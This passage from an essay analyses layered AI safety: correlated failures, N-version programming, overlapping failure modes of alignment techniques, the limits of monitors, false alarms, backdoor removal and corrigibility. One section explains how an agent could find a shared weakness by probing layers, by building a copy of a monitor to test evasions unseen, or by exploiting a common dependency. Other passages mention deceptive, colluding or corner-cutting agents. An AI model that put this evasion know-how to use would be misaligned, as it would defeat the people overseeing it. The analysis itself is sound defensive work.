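βp + [(1 − β)p]³.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, common causes contribute 0.001 to the joint failure rate and independent failures contribute less than 0.000001. The joint rate is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the rate for independent layers. The formula in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a reliability-software manual, omits the independent-failure term because it is so small.

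| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Almost all the benefit of adding layers of protection comes from the second one. After that, a developer gains far more by removing the causes of failure that the layers share than by adding layers of the same kind.

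Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reports that engineers had some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. For three layers that each fail 1% of the time, that range gives a joint failure rate between about one in 1,400 and one in 250.

The model also assumes that β stays the same as the layers improve, and Littlewood doubts this. Suppose engineers remove every independent fault from the three layers and leave the common causes alone. Each layer now fails once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100, but all three still fail together once in 1,000 times, so β has risen from 0.1 to 1. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether ordinary improvements remove common causes as quickly as other faults.

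Testing can reveal a large β but can't confirm that β is tiny. In 10,000 dangerous situations, each layer in the example fails about 100 times, and with β = 0.1 all three fail together about ten times, which testers would notice. If the three never fail together in the test, the rule from the previous section gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the joint rate, with 95% confidence. That bound is useful, but it is 300 times the one-in-a-million figure.

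### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Running several copies of the same program does not protect against its mistakes, because every copy contains them. N-version programming, the method from the previous section, is meant to avoid this by having separately written versions vote. It dates from 1978, and its supporters assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at universities in Virginia and California. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs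 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two inputs.

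Programs written by students in different states also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Their examples show that sharing a fault and failing together are different things:

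- Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.
- More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

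Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that groups of three programs deciding by majority were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs. The published counts suggest that voting made failures roughly 19 times rarer. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and in the average group of three, at least two programs failed on about 37. A designer who assumed independent failures would have expected about one, an improvement of more than 600 times. Some single programs were also more reliable than some groups of three, so the average doesn't guarantee anything about a particular group.

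The experiment had obvious limits. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, they all solved one problem, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. However, Knight and Leveson noted that the most experienced programmer's version also contained faults that others shared. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what it had done. For this problem only, the original paper rejects the assumption that versions fail independently, and it concludes that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the theory predicts. It does not claim that the method never works.

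Some systems run two versions of a program to detect errors instead of outvoting them. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and if their results differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red when their results differed. This works only where there is a safe way to stop, and it misses cases where both programs make the same mistake.

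### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained mathematically why independent teams don't produce independent failures. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. For two programs written separately, and an input chosen at random,

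Pr(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both layers would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It can't be negative, so the layers fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, half of all possible programs fail on each hard input, and every program handles the rest correctly. A typical program fails on 1% of inputs. Two programs chosen at random fail together on 2% × ½ × ½, or 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% we would expect if their failures were independent. On any particular input, one program's failure doesn't affect the chance that the other fails. But if we don't know which input came up, one program's failure shows that it was hard, and the chance that the other also fails rises from 1%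 to 50%.

In this example, a third version cuts the joint failure rate to 0.25%, and each further version halves it again. The beta-factor model predicts no such gain because it assumes that a common cause always defeats every layer. Its prediction is closer to the truth if the hard cases are impossible for every layer rather than merely difficult.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. A power station might have two emergency pumps of the same type, either of which can cool the reactor. If one fails to start, the cause is probably something that affects both, such as cold or poor maintenance, so the other is more likely to fail too.

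Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

Pr(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and a pair of programs, one from each method, fails together less often than independence predicts. The two programs never fail together if A's hard 2% of inputs doesn't overlap with B's hard 2%.

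Nobody can count on difficulty being negatively correlated between methods. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative only in a rather contrived experiment. They think it likely that the correlation will usually be positive, so forcing teams to work differently should reduce joint failures without making them independent. Even that reduction requires the two methods to be about equally good. If method B's programs are so unreliable that they fail on 60% of the inputs that are hard for A, a pair with one program from each method fails together on at least 0.6% of inputs, which is worse than two method A programs.

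Diversity can also weaken other protections. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the versions independent would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which separately written versions would all share.

### Seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai applied this way of thinking to alignment techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

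They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and chose seven that might affect many techniques:

- **Safety tax:** the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't use it.
- **Capability jump:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
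- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

Dung and Mai argued from the literature about whether each technique has each failure mode. Their summary table shows where they concluded that it does, that it doesn't, or that the case is unclear.

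| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | Capability jump, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers according to written principles | Capability jump, early deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
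| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Capability jump, early deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jump, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation (safety tax unclear) |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
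| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Safety tax (capability jump and collusion unclear) |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks into parts for AIs, trains a model on the results, and repeats | Safety tax, bad generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest techniques to apply to current models, but they share five failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone is risky. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research into combining them, though they acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice. In theory, they also favour Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which have the fewest failure modes, but they expect that competing companies won't pay for them.

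The paper's discussion doesn't always match its table. In the table, iterated amplification avoids early deception and collusion, but according to the discussion, AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Adding these would raise the technique's failure modes from two to four and weaken the case for it. For Scientist AI, a capability jump is a failure mode in the discussion but marked unclear in the table.

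The advice to favour techniques that fail differently, even if they fail more often, follows from the arithmetic. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and share a tenth of their failures (β = 0.1), both fail together about once in 925 times. A third layer of the same kind reduces this only to about once in 1,000, while an independent layer that fails 20% of the time reduces it to about once in 4,600.

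A yes-or-no comparison can't supply the numbers for such a calculation because it leaves out how likely each condition is and how often a technique fails when the condition holds. Suppose there is a 5% chance that models learn to deceive early. If they do, each of three techniques fails 80% of the time, independently of the others, and otherwise all three always work. Each technique fails 4% of the time overall. Treating these overall failures as independent gives a joint failure rate of about one in 16,000, but the true rate is about one in 39. If early deception had only a one-in-a-million chance, the same entries in the table would hardly matter.

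A list of shared faults can be misleading. In a table like Dung and Mai's, the programs by Knight and Leveson's students that had the cosine fault would all get the same entry, although they almost never failed on the same input. Techniques with no listed failure mode in common may also share one that nobody thought of. The table is therefore better evidence against assuming that techniques are independent than evidence that any pair is independent. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and ask for empirical work to test it.

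They also excluded monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which limit the harm from a model that is already misaligned. All seven techniques are meant to make the model itself safe, so they are mostly preventive. They may share more failures with each other than with a spending cap, which doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

### Errors that AI models share

In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues measured correlated errors in more than 350 language models, using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported the same year that models' mistakes become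 more similar as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges favour models that resemble them.

Shared errors weaken any layer in which one model checks another. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong, and a checker answers each question itself and raises an alarm if the answers differ. If the checker also gets half of the model's missed questions wrong, and the two wrong answers match 60% of the time, 3% of all answers are wrong and unnoticed. If the checker's errors were independent of the model's, with a 10% error rate and three wrong options chosen at random, the figure would be about 0.3%.

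*Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that N-version programming has revived, with people experimenting with many versions of one program now that language models have made each version cheap. This removes the main objection on cost but not the one about independence, because a model that writes every version may misread the specification the same way in all of them. Using models from different companies is a form of forced diversity, though the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that it will help less as the models get better.

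These measurements come from exam-style questions and job applications, where the errors are accidental. They don't show how often two models would miss the same dangerous action. A developer who relies on one model to check another has to measure that on the kind of action the check is meant to stop.

### Whether an agent can find the shared weakness

The dangerous situations considered so far arise by chance, but an agent that is trying to get past its protections can choose the situation. Supporters of layered protection reply that the agent doesn't know exactly which protections it faces and can't easily find out, because probing them may set off an alarm. Some protections also limit the agent's computing power or how far it plans ahead, which leaves it less able to attack the others.

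Suppose three independent layers each let through 1% of attempts. An agent that learns only whether an attempt got past all three needs about a million attempts on average, but one that can tell which layer stopped it and work on each separately needs about 300. So the developer should avoid revealing which layer blocked an attempt. Alarms help even more, because if each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting someone, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of causing at least one alert. But an alert protects people only if someone responds by stopping the agent and the agent can't start again in another copy.

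A capable agent may not have to probe the real system to find a monitor's weaknesses. It may have read published descriptions of common monitoring methods, or its job may give it access to the company's code. It could then build a copy of a monitor and test ways to evade it where nobody would see the failed attempts.

An agent can also try to defeat all the layers at once by looking for something they all depend on, such as a server that runs all three, an administrator's password, or a person who approves whatever the first layer has passed. A β of 0.1 estimated from accidents doesn't apply to an agent that finds such a weakness, because the agent can use it every time, which makes the effective β close to 1.

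Keeping the design secret is a useful extra protection but a poor one to rely on. A more cautious developer lists everything the layers share, separates what can be separated, and asks skilled attackers who know the whole design to attack all the layers together. The attackers' success rate is better evidence than the product of each layer's separate test results. Whether any set of layers could hold against a superhuman optimiser is disputed and harder to settle.

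## Monitoring, stopping and recovering

An alarm helps only if it is right often enough for people to act on it, and early enough for their action to matter. The mathematics of computing limits how accurate a monitor can be. But a designer can pick rules that a monitor can enforce exactly, shorten the time between an error and the response, and make most errors reversible.

### Why no monitor can be perfect

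Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) defines a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a detector could correctly tell, for every program, whether it is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on its own text and infects other programs only if the verdict is "not a virus". Either verdict would be wrong, for the same reason that no checker can correctly judge the program Contrary in Turing's proof.

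Monitoring what a program does runs into the same problem as reading its code. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into a form the computer can run, meets Cohen's definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, because it replaces a program with an altered copy of itself. A monitor must therefore tell legitimate uses of the same actions from illegitimate ones, and Cohen argues that no general method can do this precisely either.

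Cohen also points out that someone can write a detector for any particular virus, and can also write a virus that evades any particular detector. He suggests accepting some false alarms and missed viruses in exchange for catching many others. Evans (2017) likewise writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the 2021 paper discussed earlier, calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to predict whether a program will ever run a harmful routine, which is as hard as the halting problem.

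This rules out perfect prediction, but a guard could prevent the harm in their example without predicting anything. It would let the program run and refuse to carry out the harmful routine, which the proof assumes is a single explicit operation. In practice harm is rarely so explicit, and may result from a series of emails and payments that each look ordinary. The proof doesn't address how to recognise such harm. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that people can't restrict a superintelligence to programs simple enough to verify, because it would need the state of the world as its input to help with problems such as epidemics. That argument concerns limits on what the machine can compute, so designers can still restrict the actions it can take.

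Some limits apply even to practical filters. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't establish that the models people use are like that.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a simple kind of monitor can achieve. It watches each step that a program is about to take and stops the program if the step would break a rule. It has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if:

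- whether a run of the program breaks the rule depends on that run alone
- nothing that happens later can make up for a violation
- every run that breaks the rule does so at some definite step

Rules of this kind have the form "this never happens". In one of Schneider's examples, a program must never send a message after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program when it next tries to send a message. No general method can predict whether an agent will ever disable its off switch, but a monitor can check each step as it comes without that prediction.

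A monitor of this kind can't enforce the rule that every customer who pays gets the service. It can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but the seller can do nothing, and the monitor can never be certain that the service won't come. It also can't exactly enforce the rule that a program's output reveals nothing about a secret, because a single run isn't enough to determine what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

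Even some rules of the form "this never happens" are unenforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logging in for three minutes after a failure, by watching the clock and blocking every login until the time is up. But it can't enforce a rule that every request gets an answer within three minutes, because it would have to stop time if no answer came. Schneider had noticed this problem and found that the rule becomes enforceable if the limit is a number of program steps, because the monitor can stop the program before it takes too many.

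Monitors can enforce more if they can hold actions back or add new ones. An escrow service, for example, holds back a customer's payment until the seller has delivered.

An AI agent must also be unable to alter its monitor, and the monitor must cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. If a program can send messages in five ways and the monitor covers four, the agent can use the fifth to break the rule about files. An agent with free use of a computer can send messages in a great many ways, so rules are much easier to enforce on an agent that has only a few narrow tools.

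A designer can also replace a rule that nobody can check with a stricter one that a monitor can check. The travel company from the earlier examples can't write down what makes a booking unwanted, but it can block every booking that the customer hasn't confirmed. This also blocks some bookings that customers would have been happy with. Schneider warns against taking this too far by pointing out that the strictest rule allows no actions.

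### When almost every alarm is false

If no exact rule works, the monitor has to estimate whether an action is harmful, and it will make mistakes. Suppose an agent takes ten million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and falsely flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 real alarms and 99,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

Most of this monitor's alarms would be false because harmful actions are so rare. Many people overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies the same calculation to software that detects break-ins. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, 20 of them from break-ins. If the software caught every break-in and falsely flagged one harmless entry in 100,000, about two-thirds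 of its alarms would be real. If it falsely flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be.

The table shows how different improvements would affect the monitor in the example.

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms per ten million actions | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 100,094 | 1 in 1,054 |
| 100% | 1% | 100,099 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 10,095 | 1 in 106 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 1,050 | 1 in 21 |
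| 95% | 0.001% | 195 | about 1 in 2 |

Catching every harmful action hardly changes how far people can trust an alarm, whereas fewer false alarms change it a great deal.

If a person needs two minutes to check an alarm, the original monitor creates about 3,300 hours of work for every ten million actions. A company whose agents take that many actions in a day would need more than 400 reviewers. Each reviewer would see a real alarm about once in 35 hours of checking, and would probably be dismissing alarms quickly by then. If reviewers overlook half of the real alarms, they and the monitor together catch 47.5% of the harmful actions, down from the 95% that the monitor flags.

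Axelsson found no experiments on how computer security staff cope with false alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Großmann notes that human review of flagged actions improves detection but is hard to scale.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma: acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the monitor useless. One option is an automatic response that does little damage when the alarm is false, such as holding a payment for an hour. The example monitor would hold about 1,050 harmless payments for each harmful one. If each unnecessary delay costs £1, the policy pays for itself if stopping a harmful payment saves more than about £1,050.

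A second monitor can check the actions that the first one flags. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about one in twelve of the remaining alarms is real. Monitors that share mistakes will do worse.

A designer can also reduce the number of actions that need watching by limiting the agent's tools. Suppose 99% of the agent's actions only read public web pages, through a tool that can't do anything else, and all 100 harmful actions are among the other 100,000. If the same monitor watches only those 100,000, it raises 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real.

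### Removing a fault without finding it

A designer can sometimes remove a fault without knowing whether it is there. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model to make it give the answers they want on inputs they choose. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The company that built the model could have included a secret list of people whose returns always pass. In 2022 Goldwasser and others showed that an attacker can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that nobody can detect without breaking standard encryption.

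Their 2024 paper compares the remedy to washing your hands, which removes germs if there are any and does no harm if there aren't. The idea comes from methods for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last six digits, and it gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, choose a random number, say 32, and use the program three times:

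1. 7 + 32 = 39
2. 5 − 32 = 999,973 (which is −27 plus a million)
3. 39 + 999,973 = 1,000,012, or 12 after dropping the first digit

The random number cancels out, so the answer is correct if all three steps are correct, which happens about 61% of the time. After about a hundred repetitions with new random numbers, the most common answer is correct about 99% of the time, and nobody has to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

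An attacker's errors are not random, so Goldwasser and colleagues designed a version in which every query to the model is a typical input. Suppose house prices rise in a straight line with floor area, and someone has tampered with a model's price for houses of 80 square metres. The owner asks about two other sizes chosen at random. For example, if the model gives £200,000 for 50 square metres and £440,000 for 110, the line between them gives £320,000 for 80. The owner repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few sabotaged answers don't change the result. An attacker who targets one size can't control which other sizes the owner will ask about.

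The method works only if the owner knows something about the data, in this case that prices follow a straight line. Goldwasser and colleagues have versions for more complicated curves and for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, but they prove that no method works for every kind of data. The model also has to be accurate on average, which the owner can check with a small random sample. The method magnifies the model's errors, so with 100 input variables the basic version can guarantee a given error limit only if the model's ordinary errors are about 2,000 times smaller than that limit. It ensures only that the answer is close to what an honest model would have given, which may itself be wrong.

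They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models. Language models are a much harder case, because nobody knows a simple rule connecting the right answer to one question with the right answers to others. The tax office might have the same problem, since there may be no simple relationship between a tax return's contents and whether it is fraudulent.

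### Time to correct mistakes

When a monitor misses an error, the harm often depends on how long the error continues. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than people need to collect new data and retrain it. This requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. If they try, retraining changes their behaviour before anything "irreversibly bad" happens.

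Christiano uses the low-stakes setting to isolate one part of the alignment problem. If developers can keep correcting a system, they don't need it to behave well the first time it meets a new situation. They still need a training reward that captures what people want, so the difficulties with proxies remain.

Suppose the travel company's agent makes 1,000 bookings a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs £100. The company loses £1,000 a day, so it loses £10,000 if it takes ten days to notice and retrain the agent, and £3,000 if it takes three. But if the agent can empty the company's bank account in one transfer, faster retraining won't prevent that loss. The £2,000 cap on each payment brings the company closer to a low-stakes setting, especially if the company also caps the daily total.

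Harm that spreads leaves much less time to respond. Cohen ran five experiments with a virus on a shared computer, with permission and without letting it do damage. Each time, the virus gave him full control of the system in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. Someone who read the logs every morning would have been too late in all five. If the number of infected files doubles every ten minutes, one more hour of delay multiplies it by 64.

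A monitor can check an action before the agent carries it out or review it afterwards. Checking beforehand can prevent harm but slows the agent down. If each check takes two seconds, a task with 1,000 steps takes 33 minutes longer. Großmann reports that some researchers combine the two approaches to balance speed against the chance to intervene. A sensible division is to check irreversible actions beforehand and review the rest later.

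Later reviews can be long delayed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible. With a delay that long, a setting is low-stakes only if an agent can't do anything irreversible in nine days. However, this single incident doesn't establish how long discovery usually takes.

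Anthropic's April 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers of early, highly capable AI systems can learn to catch and fix misalignment even if they can't solve alignment. It says they should make building and testing the safeguards for this a top priority, and compares those safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The strategy depends on developers finding misalignment while they can still fix it, so it needs something close to a low-stakes setting.

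### Undoing harm

Many kinds of harm can be undone only for a while. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can restore a file that an agent deleted last week, but not one it deleted two months ago. Keeping backups for longer gives a slow monitor more time to catch a deletion before it becomes permanent. Other harm is permanent from the start. A company can change a password that an agent has leaked, but it can't make a leaked medical record private again.

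A monitor's errors therefore matter less for reversible actions. People could let the agent carry these out and review the alarms later, and approve only the irreversible ones in advance. If 10,000 of the ten million actions in the earlier example are irreversible, spending two minutes on each would take about 330 hours, a tenth of the time needed to check all the alarms. The people approving them would still see mostly harmless actions and might stop paying attention, so the company would have to test them with harmful examples now and then.

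Cohen describes a way to recover without identifying the infected files. The owner deletes every file written after the virus arrived. If the virus does no damage until long after it arrives, the owner loses a lot of good work, perhaps including the backups. Removing a virus from a running system is also difficult, because the virus can reinfect programs the owner has just cleaned. Cohen thinks the owner will probably have to suspend some services unless the cleaning spreads faster than the virus. He suggests isolating one group of users at a time so that the others can keep working.

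Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. If a monitor halts an agent after it has taken money from one account and before it pays it into another, the money is missing until someone repairs the records. Banks avoid this by making their databases complete both steps or neither. An agent that controls a vehicle or a chemical process also needs a safe state to stop in, which engineers have to design before anyone has to stop it.

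### Physical limits as a backstop

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) proposes limits that don't depend on software. Hardware would limit a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its program does, much as a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high. Young writes that software cannot get around such limits by argument or deception. They would complement software alignment and still apply if the software failed or someone tampered with it.

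Young supports the proposal with two theoretical claims. The first is that even a simplified form of checking one's own interpretation of instructions is as hard as the scheduling puzzle mentioned earlier. The second is that no specification can fully capture an ambiguous concept such as harm. The mathematics Young cites doesn't fully support the second claim, because it shows only that a specification can't contain more information about harm than there is to capture. Young also has to assume that it always contains less. The case for physical limits doesn't need either claim, because software can also fail through ordinary bugs.

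The paper is a short research agenda that covers only AI systems with bodies, and Young has not yet tested the idea on real robots. A robot arm that can't move faster than 25 centimetres a second gives a person a metre away at least four seconds to step aside, but it could still hand a patient the wrong medicine. Limits on force can't stop an agent from harming people by email. The nearest equivalent for such an agent is to leave out a connection, for example by running it on a computer with no link to the payment system.

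Physical limits also give people more time to respond. Suppose the motor that opens a dam's gates is geared so low that opening them fully takes six hours. If a faulty control program starts to open them in dry weather, an operator who checks every hour will find them at most a sixth open. But in a sudden storm, the same gearing could keep the operator from opening them in time.

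## What acceptance costs and the case against it

Designers who accept a limit on agents put up with some failures, give up some usefulness, and may stop looking for a solution that exists. Some critics also argue that acceptance makes no sense when nobody would survive the failure to correct it.

### Rare failures at scale

Suppose an agent fails once in a million actions, and its copies together take a billion actions a day. They fail about a thousand times a day. Making the agent ten times more reliable cuts this to a hundred, but if people then use it ten times as much, it rises back to a thousand.

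Großmann uses this argument against the view that approximate alignment is good enough. He agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. But he points out that failures can spread, for instance when an agent copies itself, and that competition may favour agents whose bad behaviour helps them perform well or stay in use. Either could happen even if the failure rate was low at release.

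Agents sometimes rely on another agent's faulty result, so one failure can cause others. If each failure causes half a failure on average, a day's thousand failures cause 500 more, those cause 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If each causes 0.9 others, the total is 10,000. At 1 or more, the total keeps growing until someone intervenes or there is nothing left to affect. Halving the original failure rate only halves these totals, whereas reducing the number each failure causes from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the total by four-fifths.

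Competition can work more slowly. Suppose one agent in a million cuts corners, and companies copy it 10% more often than the others each month because it finishes its work sooner. Its copies would make up half of all agents after about twelve years. If companies copied it 50% more often, this would take less than three years. Großmann cites experiments with self-evolving agents that suggest deviations can spread over repeated adaptation, but he gives no rate for agents in ordinary use.

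A large number of failures isn't an objection in itself, because people fail too. If people doing the same work made this kind of mistake once in 100,000 actions, they would make 10,000 mistakes a day, 9,000 more than the agents. A thousand mistyped calendar entries also matter much less than a thousand deleted medical records. The objection is stronger when the agents' failures are unlike people's. People's mistakes are usually scattered, but copies of one model share weaknesses, so a year's failures could all happen in the same hour and overwhelm the staff who repair them.

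A low failure rate for each agent also doesn't guarantee a low rate for a group. Großmann describes a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who compared single agents with organisations of several agents, all using models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites on this point established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. These studies are therefore weak evidence that groups corrupt aligned agents, but they are a good reason to test groups as well as individuals.

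Some harm involves no individual failure. Großmann gives the example of public bodies that can cope with the comments and applications they receive only because writing one takes effort. If agents remove nearly all of that effort, thousands of people can each send a legitimate comment and together overwhelm a public body, while the count of failures per action stays at zero.

### A theorem that discouraged a search

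For many measurements, quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of the possible results. A hidden-variable theory would add unknown facts that determine each result, much as the exact way someone tosses a coin determines how it lands. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that no such theory could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics.

In quantum mechanics, the average of A + B over many measurements is the average of A plus the average of B, for any two quantities. One of von Neumann's premises was that this would also hold in a state where hidden variables determined every result. For example, a particle's spin, in suitable units, is always +1 or −1 along any axis. The sum of the spins along two axes at right angles can also be measured, and the result is always about +1.41 or −1.41. If hidden variables determined all three results, the premise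 would require two numbers that are each +1 or −1 to add up to about 1.41 or −1.41, which is impossible.

The proof is valid, but a hidden-variable theory doesn't have to satisfy this premise. Measuring the sum takes a magnet pointing along a third axis, between the other two, so the result doesn't have to equal the sum of what two other experiments would have given. Only the averages have to add up. Grete Hermann, a mathematician and philosopher, criticised the premise in 1935, but few physicists noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics. John Bell saw from Bohm's work that the usual reading of the proof had to be wrong, and he published his criticism of the premise in 1966.

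It is uncertain how much the theorem itself delayed this work. Many physicists had other reasons for not being interested in hidden variables, and some historians think von Neumann claimed less than his readers did. But physicists did cite the proof as settling the question. Bell also noticed that distant events can influence each other instantly in Bohm's theory, and asked whether this was avoidable. He answered with the theorem that physicists now accept as ruling out hidden local causes. Looking for a way around von Neumann's theorem therefore led to both a working theory and a more informative impossibility result.

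Accepting a theorem is premature until someone has checked, for each premise, whether a useful system could violate it. Thornley's search through the conditions of his shutdown theorems is one such check. The condition he singled out, complete preferences, looks as harmless as von Neumann's premise about sums.

Thornley's agent that looks for facts is an example of what dropping it would mean. Suppose the agent prefers more facts to fewer when it compares two long runs or two short runs, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. If it saw a short run and a long run as exactly equal, adding a fact to one would make it prefer that one. Instead, it still has no preference, much as someone who can't choose between careers as a doctor and a musician probably still can't if the musician's salary goes up by £100. The agent can therefore care about finding facts without caring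 when it shuts down.

In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds. No one knows whether the training would work on a capable general-purpose agent, and confirming what such an agent had learned would be as hard as confirming a trained dislike of tampering. But it is no longer obvious that an agent needs complete preferences to be useful.

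Researchers at MIRI are pessimistic about corrigibility, but they also think the search has barely begun. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces their account, from the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, of workshops where mathematicians tried to design an agent that leaves its button alone. Nobody had a really good idea, but the researchers note that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory.

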